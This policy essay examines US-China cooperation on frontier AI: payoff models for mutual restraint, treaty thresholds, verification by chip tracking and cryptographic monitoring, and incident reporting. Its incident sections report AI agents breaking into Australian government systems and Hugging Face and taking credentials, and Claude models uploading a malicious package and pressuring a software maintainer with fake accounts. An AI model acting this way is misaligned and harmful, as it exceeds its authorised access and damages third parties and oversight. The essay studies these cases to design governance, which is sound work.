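Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, proposes constraints on development and deployment that states can verify and report, and that independent auditors can check. Both articles appeared in November 2026 in Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

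The proposal depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing alone. The payoffs below are illustrative and do not come from Martin and Kelly. Each pair lists the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| United States races | 3, −2 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China both do best if both hold back, but each fears being the only one to do so. Let p be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. Restraint is worth 4p − 2(1 − p) to the United States and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so restraint is better only if p is above 75%. If early detection of cheating let the United States resume in time, raising its payoff for holding back alone from −2 to 0, the threshold would fall to 50%. Verification can therefore make restraint rational with less trust between the two governments.

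But if the United States valued racing alone at 5 instead of 3, no probability would be high enough. A government will assign the higher value if it expects the winner to control superhuman AI safely and use it to dominate its rival. A government that expects to lose control of such a system will value racing as Martin and Kelly do. Evidence about the danger would then help a treaty more than better inspection would.

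### The calls to "pace the frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. A few days earlier, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic had quit the industry, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed Amodei's proposal. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

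Stokel-Walker noted that the other three stopped short of helping to work out the details. Without a number or a date, nobody can tell whether a company is keeping its word. The leading companies would also benefit from a slowdown that bound everyone, because it would preserve their lead. The two governments that matter most were unenthusiastic. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, and China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

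For a slowdown to hold, states would first have to define which activities it covers. If they limited only large training runs, developers could spend the pause improving their algorithms and then advance quickly when it ended. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts some research, which is much harder to police than a data centre.

Each host state would then need a law that binds its own developers. Competition law might otherwise stop companies from agreeing to hold back, and a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals. The law would also have to cover government laboratories, or the race would move into them. States with little frontier development would need similar rules to keep developers from relocating there.

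The United States and China would also each have to give outsiders enough access to confirm that it had stopped. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that this needs no futuristic technology, because the two governments could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. These auditors would be better at monitoring known developers than at finding a secret one, so the two governments would still have to track chips.

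Finally, the parties need to know what happens when one of them cheats or leaves. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. It also permits sanctions and, as a last resort, limited military strikes on facilities that are developing superintelligence. A strike based on wrong evidence could start a war. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production.

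These steps would take years at the usual pace of diplomacy. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends that governments prepare treaty texts with agreed red lines now, so that they can adopt them quickly after a crisis. It also recommends giving AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis. Preparing the texts now seems sensible even for governments that would not sign today, since a text drafted in the weeks after a disaster is likely to be bad.

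### Keeping a precise line up to date

Critics of red lines can object that vague ones are useless and precise ones soon go out of date. A ban on "dangerous" AI lets every developer decide that its own model is safe. A ban on training above 10²⁵ FLOP is clear, but as algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models while staying below the threshold.

The usual reply is to keep the prohibition broad and put the numbers in a technical annex that members can revise without renegotiating the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. It bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not its schedules list the chemical, so the Novichok nerve agent that poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 was already illegal as a weapon. Members agreed to add such agents to the schedules in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

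That took 27 months from the attack, which would be too slow for AI. At the rate that Ho and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 13 in 27 months. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to about 7.5 × 10²³ to catch equally capable models. One plan that Scholefield and colleagues review has states meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while other researchers suggest doing so as often as every couple of months.

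Revising thresholds frequently requires states to delegate more authority. Under MIRI's draft, the head of a technical body could change a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The approval requirement protects each country from a rule it never accepted, but it also lets either one block an urgent correction.

Technical annexes are political too, because the thresholds they set can favor one side. According to Lewis, China in conventional arms talks deliberately proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A compute threshold could have the same effect unintentionally, because American developers have far more compute and would usually reach it first. China could accept such a threshold while giving up little, and the United States would have reason to ask for one based on model capabilities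 instead. That would be fairer to both countries, but capabilities are much harder to measure than compute.

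## Verifying that other states comply

A government that was cheating on an AI agreement would give its rivals the same assurances as one that was complying, so no state can convince a rival by verifying its own compliance, however good its regulators are. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that developers' self-reports do not replace outside oversight, and the same is true of governments' self-reports.

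Rivals will hold back only if they believe the other side is complying, Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. When US Vice President JD Vance was asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause (quoted in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

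### Three ways to watch a rival

States can monitor each other without permission, using their own satellites, radars and signals interception, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. American treaties with Moscow, from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, authorised such monitoring and forbade either side to interfere with it, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. But satellites can't show what the chips in a data centre are computing, and a government often can't publish its evidence without exposing its sources. Other states then have to trust its intelligence, which may be badly wrong, as American and British intelligence about Iraq's weapons was before the 2003 invasion.

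Under mutual inspection, each side sends its own people to inspect the other. New START let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 inspections a year. A government trusts its own inspectors, but the arrangement depends on the two governments continuing to cooperate. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Mutual inspection also becomes harder to manage as more states join, since two states need two sets of inspections, while five states that all inspect each other need 20. Mutual inspection for AI would bring a rival's engineers into the buildings that hold a country's most valuable models.

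An international inspectorate, like those for nuclear and chemical materials, reports to all its members. Its findings would carry more weight with third parties, such as states that supply chips and might have to cut off a violator. It would also take longer to create, and its members would have to agree on who staffs it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how each of the nuclear agency's methods applies to AI.

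These arrangements can work together. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by what they require. Satellites need little or no access, while methods at the other end of the range need the suspected state's approval or special rules about hardware. Mutual inspection between the United States and China, backed by each side's own intelligence, is probably the most plausible start because those two countries have most of the computing power.

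### From a promise to checkable claims

The two countries might promise that no developer will train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP without prior testing. A model does not exist before its training, so the promise must be more exact. It could require a training run to pause at 10²⁶ FLOP until agreed testers have examined the partly trained model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that checkers of such a rule must confirm both that a state's declared uses of computing power comply and that it has no large undeclared uses. For this promise, they must check five claims.

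| Claim | Evidence | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| The country has this many AI chips | Manufacturers' records, owners' registers, physical counts | Chips sold before anyone tracked them |
| The chips are at these sites | Visits, cameras, remote location checks | Tampering with the chip's secret key |
| The declared work accounts for the chips' time | Logs, network records, reruns of selected work | Work that took less time than the owner says |
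| Each run paused at 10²⁶ FLOP, and testers examined the right model | Digital fingerprints of the model before and after the pause | Tests that miss a danger |
| No large site is missing from the list | Satellites, power records, informants | Small or deliberately hidden sites |

Much of this work would be the same for other rules, because checkers mostly need to establish which models, data and code the chips ran. But Baker and colleagues stress that confirming compliance with a technical rule does not prove that the rule makes anyone safer. For example, perfect verification will not help if 10²⁶ FLOP is the wrong threshold.

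### Counting chips and finding hidden sites

The research group Epoch AI has tried to count the world's frontier AI chips from public information. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

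It is easier to learn who bought a chip than where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Inspectors could start at once by visiting declared sites, counting the chips there and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

Some of this verification could begin as export enforcement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where a chip is, who is using it and what for. These methods would take about a year to introduce. American officials, exporters or accredited private auditors could carry out the checks, and the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

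Finding undeclared sites is the hardest of the five tasks. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would need for a training run, alongside Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each. The times use the earlier figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per H100-equivalent chip.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Outward signs | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide even with deliberate effort | 29 days | 7 hours |
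| 10,000 | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size | 9½ months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 9½ months |

A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts, which is roughly the level below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. In one trial, researcher Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images detected every site above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four. Detected sites still need a follow-up, because ordinary servers or a cryptocurrency mine could also draw a steady 10 megawatts. If a government is actively hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

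The threshold a treaty sets therefore largely determines whether it can be verified. A single hidden site small enough to escape satellites would need most of a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same site could reach in three days. Verifying that ban would depend almost entirely on tracking chips. Several hidden sites working together would make either limit harder to check.

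### Finding out what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The owner declares what each chip did and when, the inspectors check a selection of the declarations, and the owner shows that too little unexplained time remains for a prohibited run. A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 69 million of them. Inspectors who confirm more than 68% of the site's chip-hours can rule out a hidden run of that size there during those 90 days. For a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to confirm 99.7%.

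The owner could still exaggerate how long its permitted work took and use the spare time for something else. Inspectors therefore need to know how fast the work could have gone. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

Another approach is to restrict what the chips can do. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only a very slow connection outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange updates to the model. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access and only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. Training methods that need less communication would make the restriction less effective.

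Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which might eventually be enough by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it ran | Some versions are common; none is ready to resist a determined state | Rivals must trust the chip's supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
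| Network taps | Devices on the cables record data passing between chips | Designs and early pilots | Matching the data to declared work is an unsolved problem |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show how much work the chips did, and reruns confirm what it was | Needs research and trusted computers for the reruns | Somebody may design work to look like something else |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Could start now | A violation may involve few people, all of them loyal |
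| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start now | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants and intercepted communications | In use for other weapons | Other states can't easily check the evidence |

Using several layers of verification helps if they fail for different reasons. If each of three layers independently missed 30% of violations, fewer than 3% would escape all three. But one well-hidden site could evade several layers at once, so the real gain would be smaller.

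*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Baker and colleagues' layers fit these headings loosely. Interviews and visits are oversight, reruns and cryptographic records are proof, and monitoring built into chips or data centres is infrastructure. Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western researchers, say that the three approaches complement each other and that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

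Hardware checks would do little to verify some rules. A slowdown might also have to restrict research on better algorithms, which can require little hardware. Scher cites work finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. His list of 28 mechanisms for verifying research limits therefore relies heavily on people and paperwork, including resident auditors, searches under an international warrant, and rewards for whistleblowers. The American financial regulator's reward scheme, which he offers as a model, has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

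### Checking without seeing the secrets

Inspectors who could read a developer's model weights could also steal them. Several proposed systems avoid this by separating the evidence that inspectors hold from the data behind it. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device for this purpose that sits on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. The process has five steps.

1. The device computes a hash of the data passing through it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the contents.
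2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything they receive, so it can confirm that nothing else has leaked.
3. The developer stores the original data.
4. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the developer sends the matching data to a secure facility.
5. Computers there confirm that the data fit the hashes, rerun the work and assess whether it was permitted. The inspectors learn the result without seeing the data.

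Random selection makes this practical. Checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of catching a developer that falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there are. Catching larger violations takes far fewer checks. The figures below are for the site with 100,000 chips over 90 days, and are based on the assumptions that records cover equal amounts of chip time and that a check always exposes a false record.

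| Hidden training run | Share of the site's chip time | Checks for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32% | 8 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2% | 92 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.32% | About 930 |

A check will not always expose a false record. AI chips often give slightly different results when they repeat the same work, which leaves some room to disguise one computation as another. The device is meant to stop the results of a secret run from leaving the data centre unnoticed through the cables. It doesn't prevent the run itself, and because it covers only the cables, somebody still has to watch the building for disks and hidden transmitters.

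Both sides also need to trust the equipment. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single method can assure a buyer that a highly capable adversary hasn't sabotaged a chip. Their design therefore avoids any processor that both sides have to trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) applies the same idea to the reruns. Each side provides computers that it trusts, and the two sets of results are compared under controls that keep the data confidential.

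A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that could let a developer prove a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the code or the data. The idea also has support in China, where Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, points to cryptography that reveals nothing about a model's weights or data. But such a proof for an entire frontier training run would currently take far more computing than the run itself, so rerunning samples is more practical.

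Inspectors could test a model without exposing either side's secrets. Some Nvidia chips have a sealed area that can run only code both parties have approved. The developer could load its weights there and the testers could load their questions, without either party seeing the other's material. A fingerprint would show whether the developer later used the model that was tested. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

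### Trials so far

Most of these technologies are still designs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration of their device would cost roughly a few months' salaries for a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, the field has reached the pilot stage.

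Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes two projects for monitoring AI chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building a system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes some of their work. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan for Lucid's equipment, tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including failures. Neither firm had results to report in Amodo's account, and both have a commercial interest in making the account sound promising. Lucid's arrangement is the more useful model for governments, because a rival state will want to know how well the equipment withstood attempts to defeat it.

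Some of the developers' staff want more of this work. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### Which parts must be joint

National authorities can do most of the daily work, such as keeping the register of chips, collecting developers' declarations, licensing the monitored sites and punishing companies that lie. They also have to give foreign inspectors a legal right of entry, since a data centre's owner could otherwise turn them away. The states that make the chips can use their factories' shipping records to check whether another country's register is complete.

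The two sides have to design the monitoring equipment together, because if one designed it alone, the other would suspect a hidden way to steal secrets or falsify results. Both should be able to examine the designs, take apart randomly chosen units, and try to defeat the system before relying on it.

Neither side should control which records are opened. The inspected state would choose harmless ones, and the inspectors might choose those of most commercial value. A cryptographic coin flip solves this. Each side commits to a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and a formula combines them to pick the records. Neither side can steer the result if both must commit before seeing the other's number. Cankaya and colleagues use coin flips elsewhere in their design.

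Governments also have to agree in advance on what counts as a violation, because much of the evidence will be ambiguous. A failed rerun, for example, might mean cheating or a faulty chip. A joint commission could give the inspected state a fixed time to explain, then order a second check and publish its finding with any dissents. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, since some monitoring tools could also shut down a country's data centres.

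A state that is breaking the agreement will not protect whistleblowers who report it. Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels and asylum that extends to the whistleblower's family. Other countries would have to provide both.

### Whether partial checks are enough

The case for waiting is that a rival could defeat today's verification tools. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of work before they are ready. A government that relied on weak checks might hold back while its rival secretly went ahead.

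Both teams are nevertheless optimistic. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace missing technology. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every implementation problem they identified, and they point out that methods relying on people, such as whistleblower programmes, need little preparation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also argues that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. Inspectors need hardly any technology to confirm that a data centre is switched off. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), by David (in Somerville), a blogger who stresses that he is not an expert, concludes that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better tools would let them turn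 back on for permitted work. Verification is therefore possible without those tools, but their absence makes an agreement much more expensive and governments less likely to sign it.

Partial checks have some value even when they often fail. In the earlier illustration of a race with China, being certain to detect cheating in time lowered the level of trust that the United States needed from 75% to 50%. If it detects cheating in time with probability d, the level it needs is (3 − 2d)/(4 − 2d), so a 50% chance of detection lowers it to 67%. The checks should also make China more likely to hold back, since China gains less from cheating that the United States detects.

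The amount of checking needed depends on what states have promised. An incident channel needs very little, because neither side gains much by pretending to take part. A requirement to pause training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for testing seems verifiable with inspectors, chip records and satellites, at least while such runs need large sites. A ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP needs much better chip tracking, and limits on research or military software may never be verifiable with much confidence.

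The US and China are still at the easy end of that range. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices rather than become an arms-control negotiation. IFP, an American policy institute, wants the two governments to use the talks to prepare verification measures. These positions are closer than they sound, because engineers can test monitoring equipment together without either government promising to limit anything. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, count verification among the areas best suited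 to joint research by rivals.

Chip tracking is the most urgent part of verification. If an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Each year without tracking adds to the number of chips they would have to find, and as algorithms improve, a smaller hidden stock can do more.

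## Detecting, containing and repairing AI incidents

Testing, licensing and inspections make AI incidents less likely, but some will still happen. Somebody has to notice each incident, judge how serious it is, warn the people affected, stop the system, repair the damage and work out what went wrong. Different people have the information and authority needed at each step, and the time available ranges from minutes to months, so no single level, national or international, can do all of it.

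### Six steps and who can take them

| Step | Who has the information | Who has the power to act | Time available | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer, from its logs; the victim, from its servers | Both | Minutes to hours while the agent is active | Company and affected organisation |
| Classify | The developer, then national authorities | The developer; the host state can overrule it | Hours | National decision under common definitions |
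| Notify | The developer | The developer; the host state can compel it | About a day | Common rule between states |
| Contain | The developer and the cloud provider | Both; the host state can order them to act | Minutes to hours | Company and host state |
| Repair | The owner of the damaged system, with help from the developer's logs | The owner and the makers of its software | Days to weeks | Affected state |
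| Learn | Investigators with access to both sides | Regulators and standards bodies | Months | International |

Containment is the most urgent step. An agent that runs on its developer's own chips stops when the developer ends the process. If it has moved to rented servers, the cloud provider can shut those servers down. Suppose an escaped agent doubles its copies every six hours. One copy becomes 16 after a day and 4,096 after three days, so an international committee that needed three days to agree on a response would have thousands of copies to contain instead of one.

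If a company hesitates, the host state can force it to act. The American licence order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June suggests that a government can move quickly when it already has a suitable legal power. If copies have reached servers in several countries, each state has to deal with its own cloud providers. They can coordinate, but none should have to wait for the others' permission.

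The people who need to be notified of an AI incident, or who could learn from it, are often abroad. A developer may not know which foreign agency to call, and two governments may disagree about whether an event was serious enough to report. Common rules can specify in advance whom to contact and which events to report.

### The entry into Australia's Medicare statistics service

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, as Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. The model had trouble finding the figures and broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes data on Australia's public health insurance scheme.

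Once inside, the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. The timeline below draws on documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and on the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since entry |
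|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent enters the service (still 18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the service | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency finds the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
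| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have learned of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

Of the 92 days before the prime minister's office knew, 54 passed before OpenAI had documented the entry, another 29 before it sent the email, and the last nine inside the Australian government. Better detection would have saved the most time, but OpenAI also delayed reporting what it had found and then wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Calling the national cyber security centre could have saved several more days.

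By August the agent's activity was long over, so there was probably nothing left to contain. The warning was still urgent because another intruder could have used the same vulnerability, and Services Australia could not fix it until somebody told the agency about it.

The first notice also contained an important error. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but said publicly later that month that the model had retrieved some. An agency that relied on the email might not have changed its passwords. A duty to notify should therefore include a duty to correct and update the notice.

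OpenAI's models had accessed systems at three other Australian bodies, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used credentials that a public map sent to every visitor's browser, and obtained system settings and logs. At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed key and downloaded survey totals. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried to get past access controls but seem to have obtained only public data. OpenAI told the Victorian department on 10 September, the crime bureau on 18 September and the institute on 24 September.

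These cases show why classification is hard. The Medicare entry was plainly a break-in, but it is less clear whether a model has done anything reportable when it uses a key that somebody left in public view. A rule that covered only successful break-ins would leave out the failed attempts at the institute, which came just before the agent turned to Medicare and might have served as a warning. But national agencies would be overwhelmed with reports if the rule covered every odd request to a website.

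### What either government could compel

Australia had full power over its own servers, so it could take the service offline, search it for traces of the agent and repair it. But it needed American help to make OpenAI hand over logs stored in the United States or stop using the model there. Treaties on legal assistance let police in one country ask another for evidence, but such requests require a criminal investigation and usually take months.

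It was also unclear whether a crime had been committed. Computer offences generally require somebody to intend the unauthorised access, and OpenAI says it did not intend any. Albanese sought advice on whether to refer the case to the police. His government's review later recommended looking at options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Such an offence could make a company liable for inadequate precautions even if nobody there intended its agent to break in.

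The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, examined reporting obligations, criminal law and how Australian agencies share information with each other. One of its 18 recommendations was that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. The government accepted all 18 in November, but this created no reporting duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. The government also plans a dedicated regulator with significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Like the EU's AI Office, such a regulator would have little leverage over a developer that sold nothing in its market.

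The United States had authority over OpenAI, its staff and its records. American prosecutors can demand documents, and the main federal hacking law covers some computers abroad, though it too requires intentional access. The United States could have required an early warning, but no federal law obliged OpenAI to report the incident to the American or Australian government. Australia needed that warning but could not force OpenAI to give it.

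OpenAI has since apologised, first in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) and then before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, promised changes at the inquiry, including immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. The company is also paying for part of the repair, with credits for Australian governments and businesses from a $1 billion cyber defence fund. All of this is voluntary, and OpenAI could narrow or drop the promise.

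### Other incidents of 2026

OpenAI found the Australian breaches only because it began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It first saw the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). An ordinary cyber security team could make the same mistake, so whoever classifies an incident also needs people who understand how developers train models. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), on 26 August, with a link to a report by METR, an outside evaluator.

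By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, starting with cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a website. Its models had also used American government websites in unexpected ways, though they took only public information from the financial regulator's site. Transluce, an independent research lab, found more such activity, including a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Some of what Transluce found was not clearly attributable to OpenAI. Outsiders can therefore detect an agent from the traces it leaves on the open web, but they may need the developer's logs to establish whose agent it was.

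Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic could end the test at once, but only the repository's operator could remove the package, and only the people who had installed it could clean their machines. Even when a developer can contain an incident quickly, repair can therefore depend on people in many countries whom it does not know.

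Governments can also cause AI incidents. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and disabled cyber safeguards. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no harm resulted. A reporting duty that binds only developers would miss such an incident. Reporting duties should therefore cover anyone who runs a frontier model with its safeguards turned off, including governments.

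### Reporting duties and their deadlines

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | In force | Developer to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Many duties for these systems postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Provider to the authority of the member state where the incident happened | Usually 15 days; less for deaths and critical infrastructure |
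| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developer to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

None of these laws guarantees that a foreign state harmed by an AI incident will be notified. The EU rule for high-risk systems comes closest, since reports go to the country where the harm occurred, but only if that country is an EU member. For general-purpose models, the AI Office receives the report and has no duty to forward it to a government outside the EU. California's law lets officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. New York's deadline is much shorter, but its reports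 also go to a state office.

Many incidents may not be reportable. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that steals spending statistics from a foreign server probably falls outside the definition. A "serious incident" under EU rules covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. It is debatable whether the Medicare entry would count. EU investigations also have to deal with the exemption for research.

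Reporting deadlines also do little for detection, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. If the clock had started on 12 August, when OpenAI had documented the Medicare entry, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. Both dates are earlier than the email of 10 September, but neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. A strict deadline may even discourage a company from looking closely at its old logs. Reporting rules therefore need to come with a duty to monitor agents while they run, and only the host state can enforce that duty inside a developer's test environment.

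### The channel between the United States and China

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), which probably made it easier to accept. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the system at the White House later that month (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). It is supposed to let either country warn the other directly of a serious incident involving its models.

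The agreement left most practical details open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November, public statements still did not establish what counts as serious enough for an alert, who would staff the channel or what either side would do after receiving an alert.

Each gap could make the channel useless in an emergency. Without a threshold, an American official who learns of a break-in at a Chinese university has to decide under pressure whether it is worth admitting. If nobody with technical knowledge is on duty, a warning sent at three in the morning will wait, as OpenAI's email did. The two countries have had trouble communicating in a crisis before. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

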